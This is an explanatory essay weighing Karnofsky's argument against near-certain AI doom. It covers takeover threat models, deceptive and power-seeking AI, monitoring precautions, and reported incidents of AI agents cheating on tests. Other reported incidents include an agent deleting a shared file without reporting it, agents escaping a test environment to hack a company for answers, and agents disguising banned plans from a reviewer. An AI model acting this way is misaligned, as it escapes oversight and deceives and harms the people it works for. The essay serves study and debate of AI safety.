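# Karnofsky's "Success without dignity" and the case against near-certain AI doom

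## Near-certain doom and what Karnofsky denied

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, published the essay "Success without dignity" in March 2023. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written eleven months earlier that humanity had practically no chance of surviving advanced AI. Yudkowsky holds that humanity is nowhere near solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its developers or users intend, and will die as a result. Karnofsky replied that even if humanity handles this problem badly, it has a real chance of avoiding AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control of the world from humans.

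Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent years on alignment theory and now mostly warns the public and governments about AI. Karnofsky came to the subject through philanthropy. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and was its chief executive. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, it has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015.

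In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of protocols for managing the risks of powerful AI. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the hire in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* before the company had announced it. Amodei's brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, is a former roommate of Karnofsky's. Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and he has disclosed a financial interest in both companies through his wife. He took the Anthropic job almost two years after the essay, though the personal ties are older. A reader may fairly discount some of what he has said since 2025 about how AI companies handle risk, but can still check the 2023 argument step by step.

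### Dignity as a quantity

Yudkowsky's post of April 1, 2022, announced a new MIRI strategy, "death with dignity". It opens by claiming that humanity will not solve alignment and will not even try very hard. He sketches how the end might look from inside a leading laboratory. A researcher who studies the internals of neural networks finds a hint that the newest model may be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what to do, but nobody knows, because being able to spot such a plan does not mean knowing how to build a system without one. With competitors close behind and the evidence uncertain, the project goes on. Yudkowsky adds that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world a year or so later.

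The date confused readers, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, still introduces the post as "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky endorsed a clarification that only the title and the last answer in the post's question-and-answer section were jokes. MIRI had not adopted the strategy in the title, and the last answer assures a worried reader that it was of course all a prank. He meant the rest, although his "0%" is a colloquial way of writing "very small". Not everyone at MIRI shared his estimate. In a survey about a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied had put the risk at between 66% and 98%.

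Most of the post concerns a problem of motivation. If the chance of survival is close to zero, then a heroic project that doubles it leaves it close to zero, and it becomes hard to see why anyone should bother. Yudkowsky's remedy is to change the unit of account. He measures dignity, his word for how well humanity tries, in log odds of survival. For a probability of survival p, that is

log₂(p / (1 − p))

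Each additional unit, or bit, doubles the odds. How much a bit raises the probability depends on the starting point. Plotting probability against bits gives the "logistic success curve", an S-shaped line that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. For example, a 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999, and doubling those odds gives 2 to 999, or about 0.2%. A 33% chance is odds of 1 to 2, and doubling those gives even odds, or 50%.

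| Chance of survival | Log odds, in bits | Chance after one more bit | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 33.3% | −1.0 | 50% | 16.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Every row of this table represents the same gain in dignity. The unit appeals to someone who believes humanity is in the top row because his work still makes a difference he can measure. Yudkowsky says he fought hardest in the years when the chance of survival looked closer to 50%, because the curve was steeper there.

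So Yudkowsky does not recommend giving up in the post, since that would lower the log odds. He also tells readers not to lie about how much hope there is, and not to act as if a convenient assumption were true because they think all is lost otherwise. He grants that enough bits from enough people would add up to survival. He also grants that his picture of the world might be wrong in some lucky way, and that people who had kept working within the unpleasant reality would then be in a position to use the luck. He does not expect it, partly because he thinks plans in this field that look workable usually fail in practice.

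Karnofsky accepts the curve but denies that humanity is stuck at the bottom of it. This matters for what people should do because, as the table shows, one bit of improvement raises the chance of survival about eighty times as much when that chance starts at 10% as when it starts at 0.1%.

### Why the pessimists expect failure

The "dignity" post mostly assumes its bleak premise. Yudkowsky (2022) gave his reasons two months later, in June, in *AGI Ruin*, which lists 43 points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, would kill everyone. Neither post is a reply to Karnofsky's essay, which came later.

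Yudkowsky begins the list by setting a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AI that does the job required of it with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for a proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He also says that nothing on the list is impossible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his view, they lack the time and the repeated attempts that science normally needs to produce such a textbook.

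Developers don't get repeated attempts because of what he calls the first critical try. They can learn a lot from systems too weak to do great harm, but at some level of ability a misaligned system can kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Their alignment method has to work the first time they run a system at that level, and no authority can tell them beforehand which details matter.

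Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that experience with weaker systems will prepare developers for stronger ones. Developers cannot train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so all the training has to take place under safe conditions, and the good behavior has to carry over to dangerous ones. Some faults may not appear in weaker systems at all. An AI can choose to overpower its makers only once it is strong enough, and a laboratory imitation of that choice may teach it little about the real one. He also expects deliberate deception to emerge with greater ability. If it emerges at about the typical point for a problem of superintelligence, he reasons, then around half of these problems will first appear after it, when the system's outward behavior is no longer good evidence. And if ability rises suddenly, many safeguards may fail at about the same time.

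Yudkowsky's evidence for this last point is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people only to leave descendants, and for a very long time their behavior roughly served that end. Then, late in the process and very quickly, people acquired technology that included contraception, and their behavior stopped serving that end. Yudkowsky treats this as the one observed case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. The case is suggestive, but it is only one case, and natural selection differs in many ways from how engineers train a neural network. He anticipates that objection and doesn't find it persuasive. Anyone who finds the analogy weak will find this part of the list much less compelling than the point about the first critical try, which doesn't depend on the analogy.

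Yudkowsky argues that stopping at weak, safe systems would not be enough, because other developers would go further. Chips are widely available and algorithms keep improving, so he supposes that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five more could. If the leaders all refrained, they would only delay this. He concludes that someone has to perform a pivotal act, a decisive intervention, usually with the help of an AI, that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is an AI that builds tiny machines to burn all the GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He does not advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. Nobody has found a "pivotal weak act", something an AI could do that is harmless enough to be safe but powerful enough to stop all the other developers, and he thinks none exists.

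Together, these points imply that developers cannot safely experiment on any AI powerful enough to stop the other developers.

The same camp now puts more emphasis on policy. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025), and they call for an international halt to its development. In *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) also expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, but they say a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. Soares was still urging immediate action in September 2026, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026).

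### The claim in the essay

Before "Success without dignity," Karnofsky had written one story of failure with AI and two of success. The success stories differ in how abrupt the takeoff is, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Both depend on a leading AI company and an organization for standards and monitoring making many good decisions. A pessimist could answer that real institutions do not make decisions that well. In the essay, Karnofsky considers what chance of success remains without those good decisions.

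"Success without dignity" considers what Karnofsky calls a minimal-dignity future. In it, the communities and research fields concerned with existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence from 2023, and they produce no highly surprising research or other insights. Karnofsky argues that even then humanity has a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding AI takeover, which he defines in a footnote as something like more than 10%.

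That is a weaker claim than the title may suggest. Someone who thought takeover 85% likely if the field stopped growing would agree with it. It is not Karnofsky's overall forecast, because the field might well grow, and he would then expect the odds to improve. The condition is also less severe than it sounds, because the field would still exist and AI companies could still spend money on making their products reliable for commercial reasons, such as fear of lawsuits.

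Karnofsky's thesis covers only AI takeover. He notes that advanced AI brings other risks but sets them aside, so a future in which people keep control of AI and use it terribly would count as a success by this measure. He also insists that the essay should not make anyone relax. He thinks events could go many different ways, and that additional effort does the most good in such a situation. He puts the burden of proof on those who think takeover is nearly certain, because takeover is a fairly specific event, the minimal-dignity condition leaves most of the future open, and he has seen no argument strong enough to make takeover certain. He concedes that many readers will find his picture of success vague and wishful, and that they may be right.

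Karnofsky draws that picture using a method he calls nearcasting. A nearcast is a forecast that assumes transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, will arrive soon and be built with methods close to today's. The assumption may be false, but it lets the forecaster discuss particular training methods and precautions instead of an unspecified future machine. It also ties the argument to early 2023, which is what "today" means in the essay.

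In his nearcast, Karnofsky divides the problem in two. The first half, the initial alignment problem, is to reach the first AI systems that are both safe and "human-level-ish", his term for AI that roughly matches human abilities overall but has its own strengths and weaknesses. He thinks this could turn out anywhere from trivially easy to extremely hard. The second half, the deployment problem, is that even once such safe AI exists, someone may still deploy an irrecoverably dangerous AI through carelessness, through malice, or because AI has advanced beyond the level at which the early precautions worked. Others often discuss this half in terms of pivotal acts, but Karnofsky avoids that framing because he sees other ways for things to go well.

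The division itself is disputed. According to *AGI Ruin*, there is no useful stage between the two halves, because the first AI worth aligning is already strong enough for a pivotal act. Karnofsky's route depends on such a stage, in which AI is weak enough for imperfect precautions to hold but, in large numbers, capable enough to help with what comes next. Both halves have to go well, so their chances multiply. If the first had one chance in three, and the second had one chance in three once the first had succeeded, the chance of both would be 11%, just above his threshold. His thesis can therefore hold even if each half is more likely to fail than to succeed. To defeat it along this route, a pessimist has to show that at least one half is close to hopeless.

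## Could the first human-level AI turn out safe by luck?

Karnofsky starts his discussion of the initial alignment problem with how developers built language models in early 2023. They first trained a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Then they adjusted it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score. In his nearcast, people do the scoring. He thinks danger is the likely but not certain result by default, and he names four unknowns that would decide the outcome.

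### What training might produce

One unknown is how accurately models are scored in training. If a model can get a better score by deceiving, manipulating or overpowering the people who grade it, training will teach it to do so. Karnofsky thinks AI companies might invest in accurate scoring for ordinary business reasons. For instance, he thinks they might break tasks into parts that people can check or use AIs to supervise other AIs. He thinks moderate investments could help a lot.

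Much also depends on which rule a model learns from its grades. The same good grades fit both "do what the supervisor is hoping I'll do" and "do whatever gets the highest grade", but these rules lead to different behavior once the supervisor can no longer check the work. Karnofsky argues that pretraining may favor the intended rule, because a model trained on so much human writing already has a well-developed concept of what people mean by a request. It will also have the concept of fooling a supervisor, but an AI at roughly human level would find it hard to fool even a basic audit, so training might steer it away from trying. In that case, a little reinforcement learning could be enough to settle the model on the intended rule.

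Safety also depends on what supervisors grade. In outcome-based training, an AI takes many steps that nobody supervises or necessarily understands, and people grade only the result. In process-based training, they approve each step. Outcome-based training makes it much easier to reward a trick by mistake. Approving each step can still teach an AI to do what people think they want instead of what they actually want, but Karnofsky considers this a less serious problem.

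Karnofsky's last unknown is whether a capable AI naturally becomes a maximizer, an AI that pursues some ambitious goal as far as it can. He says only that the question is open and that current methods are not clearly set up to produce maximizers.

Karnofsky thought the leading models of early 2023 looked fairly good on these counts, because they combined a great deal of pretraining with "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning". He could imagine AI becoming transformative with a few additions, such as greater scale, a longer memory and the ability to delegate tasks to copies of itself. But he guessed that actual development would go worse than this, with more outcome-based training.

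Developers could also take precautions that could work with luck and without a breakthrough. Karnofsky gives three examples and has a reason to think each might work on a human-level AI, even if it would fail against a much stronger one.

- Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to make the best case that another AI is dangerous, while people investigate a random sample of the accusations so that training discourages spurious ones. A human-level AI should be well suited to finding flaws in systems similar to itself, and people can still judge its arguments.
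- They could search intensively for situations in which a model misbehaves, which is known as red-teaming, and train the misbehavior away. This works best on a model that cannot yet spot the signs that it is in a test.
- They could train a model on its own internal states, for example by penalizing internal signs of dishonesty. The model might learn to hide those signs instead, but that may be too hard for an AI at human level.

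### An AI that imitates Alice

Soares doubts that an AI could be made safe this easily and still help with original alignment research, where help matters most. He made this argument to Karnofsky in late 2022, after reading drafts of Karnofsky's earlier writing on AI risk, so it is not a reply to "Success without dignity", though the essay points readers to it as an opposing view. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) sets out both positions, and Soares reviewed the whole text.

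They both call an AI dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower humans, pursues convergent instrumental subgoals, and does not reliably avoid plainly dangerous actions. Convergent instrumental subgoals are aims useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and not being switched off. Plainly dangerous actions, which Karnofsky abbreviates as POUDA, are those any overseer would see as unintended and dangerous, such as designing and releasing a bioweapon. They also agree that if developers push AIs toward ever more creative, superhuman work and mostly grade the outcomes, the AIs will learn to pursue these subgoals, and will learn to avoid dangerous actions only where an overseer would catch them. Karnofsky therefore accepts that one obvious way of building powerful AI is dangerous, and disputes only the claim that every way of building it is dangerous.

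To find out where he and Soares disagreed, Karnofsky proposed a training method that he considered well toward the safe end of the range. It starts with a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and assumes that pretraining gives it the raw ability to stand in for the best alignment researchers. Developers then use a very small amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps ten episodes, to get it to act exactly as a particular researcher, Alice, would. They don't train it to outperform humans, and ten episodes give them few chances to reward a trick. Karnofsky and Soares agree that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe.

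Soares expects an unfaithful one. Early in training, the model improves by learning shallow facts, such as that Alice's favorite color is blue, or that when she finishes examining one neuron she starts on another. Eventually these run out. To predict her any better, the model has to predict what she does once she has decoded every neuron and must work out how they fit together, which is unlike any earlier situation. Soares thinks the model may fail to learn such moves and instead decode the first neuron again or write many words that lead nowhere, in which case it is useless. Or it learns the general habits behind the moves, like asking what the larger goal is, gaining knowledge and options, and finding and removing obstacles. These habits are convergent instrumental subgoals, and they would serve any other goal just as well as they serve Alice's research.

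Soares worries in particular about the habit of asking "what am I actually trying to do here, and why?" A researcher who keeps asking this sometimes ends up changing the goal, much as a person may think hard about something they have always cared about and decide they really care about something else. A model that does this often, in situations far outside its training, may arrive at goals nobody intended. Soares adds that developers can't just turn the habit off, because it is part of how the model makes progress at all.

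The model will also learn some of Alice's restraint. It will correctly predict that she would not murder someone to get more research money, even if she could do it undetected. But Soares gives several reasons why restraint that survives truly strange situations would take much more training:

- Human writing is full of people pursuing instrumental subgoals, in every sort of context. It has no comparably rich supply of people refraining from dangerous actions.
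- Alice's good behavior fits bad motives as well. If she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she still wouldn't kill strangers for their money, because that is a poor way to get paperclips. So training never forces the model to capture her real motives.
- A model that is slightly wrong about how to gain options will notice that it isn't gaining them, and correct itself. Nothing similar corrects a slightly wrong idea of what Alice would refuse to do.
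- Restraint gets in the way of almost any goal, so there is a constant pressure to find loopholes in it.

If Soares is right, the model becomes useful and dangerous at about the same point, and becomes reliably restrained only much later. Both men accept that nobody would then know how to fix it, and that with many developers racing, some would deploy it anyway.

### Where the exchange leaves the odds

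Soares was about 85% confident in this view. Karnofsky thought it much less likely, at least for some imaginable training methods, but could imagine someone reaching 70% confidence after thinking about it in far more detail than he had. He said that if the Alice method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe, powerful AI, he would treat "we just get lucky" as a real possibility, since more realistic methods share its key properties and extra effort could raise the odds. If the chance was 10% or less, he would conclude that people needed major advances in understanding the insides of models, in checks and balances, or in new training methods.

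These numbers are closer together than they look. Suppose the Alice method is certain to fail if Soares is right, and has a two-thirds chance of producing a safe AI if he is wrong, since it could still fail for other reasons. Then 85% confidence in his view leaves a 10% chance of safety, and 70% confidence leaves 20%. The two-thirds figure is only illustrative, but the example shows how a modest disagreement about a single argument can move someone from one of Karnofsky's conclusions to the other. Soares bases his near-certainty of doom on many separate routes to failure, not on this argument alone.

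Others can't easily check Soares's 85%. He told Karnofsky that it comes from a sort of game against himself, in which he proposes a way for the AI to go wrong after training, then looks for training data that would have prevented it, then looks for a subtler way to go wrong, and so on. He suspected that Karnofsky would find this answer frustrating. Karnofsky's grounds aren't much firmer. He relies on his own sense of how creative work happens, and on conversations with machine learning researchers who, he thinks, understood Soares's intuition and rejected it. He calls this a huge judgment call and says he is not at all confident in it.

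Karnofsky makes two replies to the argument itself. First, restraint may be easy to learn, because the AI only has to avoid egregiously awful actions and doesn't need to want a glorious future for humanity. Second, alignment research may be narrower work than Soares supposes. Karnofsky can imagine an AI doing alignment research of any quality while being dumb in many ways and not prone to reflection that changes its goals. He suspects the second reply matters more, because if research did take an AI so far from its training, he too would find reliable restraint much less plausible.

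Neither reply persuaded a later reviewer on the forum LessWrong, who appears to be the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. The reviewer finds little support in the exchange for the first reply, and also questions both men's assumption that an accurate imitation of a human would be safe, since plenty of people would abuse unlimited power. On the second reply, the reviewer sees mostly a clash of intuitions but leans toward Soares, because even purely mental work involves planning how to think and reflecting on one's methods. The reviewer is also unsure whether an imitation could be good enough to be useful without being too good to be safe, and concludes that neither side has a "slam dunk case" and that ignoring the danger without much stronger arguments would be deeply unwise.

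Evenly balanced arguments are nearly enough for Karnofsky's thesis, since he only needs to show that this half of the problem is not close to hopeless, but they give no support for relying on luck.

### Cheating and power-seeking

Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in early 2023, a shift Karnofsky had feared. It is central to the models that reason at length and work as agents. But in July 2025, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said the change had gone better than he expected. He had assumed that developers would give AIs very long, open-ended tasks, such as making money by any means, and reward them based on the result. Instead, they had got surprisingly far with short tasks, mostly in coding, whose results are easy to check.

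Karnofsky's argument depends on a distinction, taken from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, between an AI that is misaligned and one that also seeks power. A misaligned AI has aims its developers didn't intend. It isn't necessarily trying to gain power over people, just as most humans have some bad drives and still do useful, peaceful work. Karnofsky compares an AI trained on short coding tasks to a career software engineer, who has probably learned to cheat now and then and to play office politics, but has had little practice in taking over the world. He says natural selection was a much harsher training process, since people had decades to gather power and were then rewarded for using it. He thought current models were plainly misaligned but showed only small signs of seeking power. He also said that nobody knows how the cheating generalizes, and that tasks may get longer.

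In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests in which models had to find a hidden piece of text within set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all of the models cheated, with three OpenAI models doing so in 11% to 14% of 475 runs each and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9%. CyberScoop reported that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspected training techniques were responsible. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception.

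The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

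This spread supports part of Karnofsky's case. If reinforcement learning made heavy cheating unavoidable, no leading model would have a cheating rate below 1%. Some developers have evidently found ways to grade models' work more accurately or train models not to cheat, all while selling commercial products, much as he predicted. But a low rate in a test does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere, especially if models can recognize a test.

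It is more doubtful that cheating would lead to nothing worse. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, reports that his colleagues at Anthropic saw models learn to cheat in the company's real training environments and then show "egregious misalignment" in other situations, though no one had set out to produce it. Anthropic found something similar in August 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The same article says that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Their goal was the narrow kind Karnofsky has in mind, but any overseer would call their methods dangerous. So short tasks don't reliably keep an AI on the harmless side of his distinction.

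Hubinger thinks alignment may well be very hard, but he does not treat such findings as proof of doom. In early 2024 he estimated how likely each of three sources of misalignment was to be catastrophic, and he revisited them in November 2025.

| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, as estimated in 2024 | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
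| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but so far in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Hardly begun, and still his main worry |

The first row bears on Alice, whose imitator learns almost everything in pretraining. Hubinger had argued that training a model purely to predict text should produce a predictor rather than an agent with its own goals, and he thinks this has held up as models have grown. Soares could answer that no model has done research like Alice's through prediction alone, and that he expects trouble when one does. The last row concerns the kind of training that Karnofsky once took for granted. An AI that learns to run a business for profit over a long period practices acquiring resources and influence. Hubinger saw developers moving toward such training, and if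 they continue, the reliance on short tasks behind Karnofsky's optimism will have been temporary. Even so, the upper ends of the 2024 estimates add up to 50%, far from certainty, although they leave out the problem of supervising AIs smarter than their supervisors.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Karnofsky and Soares also discussed what evidence might bring their views closer together. Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if AIs did really useful alignment research, without disaster, while developers still trained them in roughly the same way as at the time and the AIs still seemed silly in many ways. At a minimum, an AI would have to be the top contributor to a paper about as impressive as the weaker items on a list of well-regarded alignment work, and the paper would have to show serious work on the problem rather than a weird trick. Karnofsky would move toward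 Soares if AIs often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but still produced no such alignment paper. Soares agreed only in part, because he could imagine clear signals of this kind but considers much of what people call alignment research hopeless, so the two might disagree about whether a given paper counts.

The best candidate so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set teams of AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour and saw the model's scores on several benchmarks. It then tried again, and kept going for up to two days. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results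 on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The researchers then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas to compare with the agents' methods, giving each person up to eight hours. The human ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had one attempt and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 training examples. Sonnet 5 brought Opus's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

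This is useful alignment research, and the AIs did most of the inventing. It fits Karnofsky's second reply quite well, because each attempt was a narrow task in a fresh session and nothing in the results suggests the agents had to rethink their goals to succeed. About 2.4% of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. Most of the cheating was re-running an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI reviewer.

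It probably doesn't meet the test, however. Soares had already granted that a shallow imitator could analyze a thousand neurons after watching people analyze ten. He thought the next step required dangerous habits, because there is no plan or score to follow. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to improve, and the agents mostly refined methods that dominate the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were variations on one approach. People chose the faults, built the benchmarks and designed the study. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to work with when a fault is too new to have a benchmark. The disputed kind of research therefore remains untested. The better AI gets at original work in other sciences, the more a lack of such work in alignment would support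 Soares's view.

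## How safety could last without one decisive intervention

Suppose one company has solved the initial alignment problem and has safe AI that is roughly as capable as people. The deployment problem remains. Developers will use the human-level AIs to help build more advanced ones, and Karnofsky expects the simple precautions to work less well as AI advances. For instance, people will struggle to judge a debate between AIs that argue better than people do. Building powerful AI will also get cheaper, until someone especially careless or malicious can do it.

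### The case for a pivotal act, and the case against

Pessimists conclude that the first developer to succeed must use its AI to stop all the others. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sponge, which is safe but would not prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later. He thinks most proposals to use AI only for harmless things have the same defect. An AI that posts well-argued explanations on social media might improve public debate, but it would not stop the rival.

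Yudkowsky also argues that no harmless task would be enough. If people could already stop every other developer, they would not need to wait for AI. So the AI has to do something people could not have worked out for themselves, against opponents about as capable as those people, and he thinks anything that can do this is too powerful to be safe just by being weak. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concludes that if the spread of AGI would kill everyone, preventing that is the obvious use for a safe AGI, assuming it makes sense to build one at all.

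Planning a pivotal act has its own dangers. According to *Pivotal act intentions*, members of a team that plans to shut down other projects by force will start to suspect each other of wanting to back out, which will make the team hard to manage. If the team obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to act before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves, and may do something rash. These are good reasons not to organize a company around such a plan, but they don't show that a pivotal act is unnecessary.

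Karnofsky thinks safety might last without the single decisive act by one AI that Yudkowsky asks about. He considers what a huge number of human-level AIs could do in a few months of ordinary work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested that they might put in thousands or even millions of person-years. They could study alignment, measure risks, and build something like antivirus software for dangerous AI, or ways for rivals to verify each other's promises not to build unsafe systems. Other AIs would be speeding up capabilities research at the same time, but Karnofsky doesn't think safety research has to keep up with it for long, because one decisive result could be enough.

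### Three results that might be enough

Safety would depend least on governments if researchers found a cheap alignment method that kept working as AIs became more capable than people. Because the method would be cheap, even a company with no interest in AI risk would have commercial reasons to use it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was looking for such a method when Karnofsky wrote, but nobody has found one so far.

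Another possibility is that a convincing demonstration of danger, with AIs helping to make the case, could persuade policymakers to enforce strict standards and monitor developers. Karnofsky adds that a government or coalition with a lead in AI might use it to stop everyone else's development. That comes close to a pivotal act, though a state would carry it out and no single AI would have to do it alone. He concedes in a footnote that such a regime would be more "dignified" than the future he set out to defend. This route therefore relies partly on competence that the essay assumes will be lacking, which is a weakness given the political record since 2023.

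There may also be no bad behavior to demonstrate. Karnofsky said in 2025 that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to stay helpful and honest, and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. Researchers might find hints of deception in its internal states, but he doubts these would convince anyone if the AI never behaved badly. But some AIs may not wait. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI facing deletion might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, and that others might overrate their chances or want something well short of world domination. A failed attempt by one of these AIs would be the demonstration Karnofsky has in mind.

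His last example is that computer security could come to favor defenders. Attackers have long had the advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. If AIs became good enough at finding and patching flaws, defenders might be able to contain even extremely capable AIs.

By late 2026, AI was good at finding flaws. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

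In one respect this is how Karnofsky would want it to go, since relatively careful developers got there first and a replacement already exists. But if two companies made such discoveries independently, a third probably can, and the replacement protects only those who have installed it. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch, and even so it is due only in the first half of 2027. The National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs three days before the announcement, according to The Record (December 2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*

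Repairs are the bottleneck for ordinary software too. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026), the Associated Press reported that organizations were racing to patch flaws AI had found, and that patching can itself cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed patching for an outage at the NSA. The government and the affected companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused that month's outages or that the outages were connected. The strain may pass once people have repaired the oldest and weakest software, but it supports the warning in *You don’t understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* that innovation alone may not give defenders the advantage. Karnofsky's route to safety needs AIs that find and fix flaws and institutions that can install the fixes in time, and so far AI has sped up finding flaws much more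 than installing fixes.

### Safety in numbers

Any of these results could leave misaligned AIs rare compared with aligned ones. Karnofsky thinks the aligned majority could then keep misaligned AIs rare. Aligned AIs would help people enforce standards and watch for AIs that had escaped control. Their work throughout the economy would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to acquire money and computers unnoticed. Each misaligned AI they stopped would increase their relative majority and make the next one easier to stop.

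Karnofsky had used the same reasoning to argue that AI is dangerous. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he warned that AIs no more capable than humans could still defeat humanity if they outnumbered it, had more resources and coordinated against it. Numbers help whichever side most of the AIs are on, so this part of the argument depends heavily on how well the initial alignment problem is solved.

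The essay considers three objections to the whole picture: that takeoff may be too fast, that attack may be easier than defense, and Soares's argument that capable AIs will have dangerous ambitions. Karnofsky puts each below 50%. Suppose each is 50% likely, each would be fatal, and they are independent. The chance that all three are wrong is then 12.5%, still above his threshold of 10%. At 60% each, the chance is 6.4%. The objections are probably related, since a fast takeoff would also help an attacker, and this raises the chance that all three are wrong. But a reader has to find them only slightly more persuasive than Karnofsky does to end up near or below his threshold.

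### How long AI stays near human level

This work takes time, and a fast takeoff might not leave any. Karnofsky expects takeoff to be explosive by historical standards. He cites an analysis by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which implies that only months could separate human-level-ish AI from far more capable AI. But he thinks months could be enough for a lot of work, and he had seen no reason to think AI would probably skip the human-level stage.

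Whether safety lasts depends heavily on what happens when AIs start improving AI. Better chips and software could be used to run more AIs of about the same ability or to make each AI more capable. A sudden increase in numbers would strain the precautions designed for human-level AI, but they might hold. A sudden increase in ability would take AI beyond the range those precautions were designed for. Karnofsky admits in a footnote that the increase in ability seems more likely to him, although he finds it hard to tell. This is a large concession, because the kind of takeoff he prefers is the one he considers less likely.

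Bensinger and colleagues see no reason for AI to pause at the level of the best humans. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can redesign a digital mind quickly, even after deployment. These are good reasons to think AI will pass human level, but they are little help in estimating how many months or years that will take.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gives a much shorter estimate. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that superintelligence will come from AI that works on the same principles as the brain, not from today's language models. He guesses that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. He estimates that going from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence will take two years at most, and possibly almost no time.

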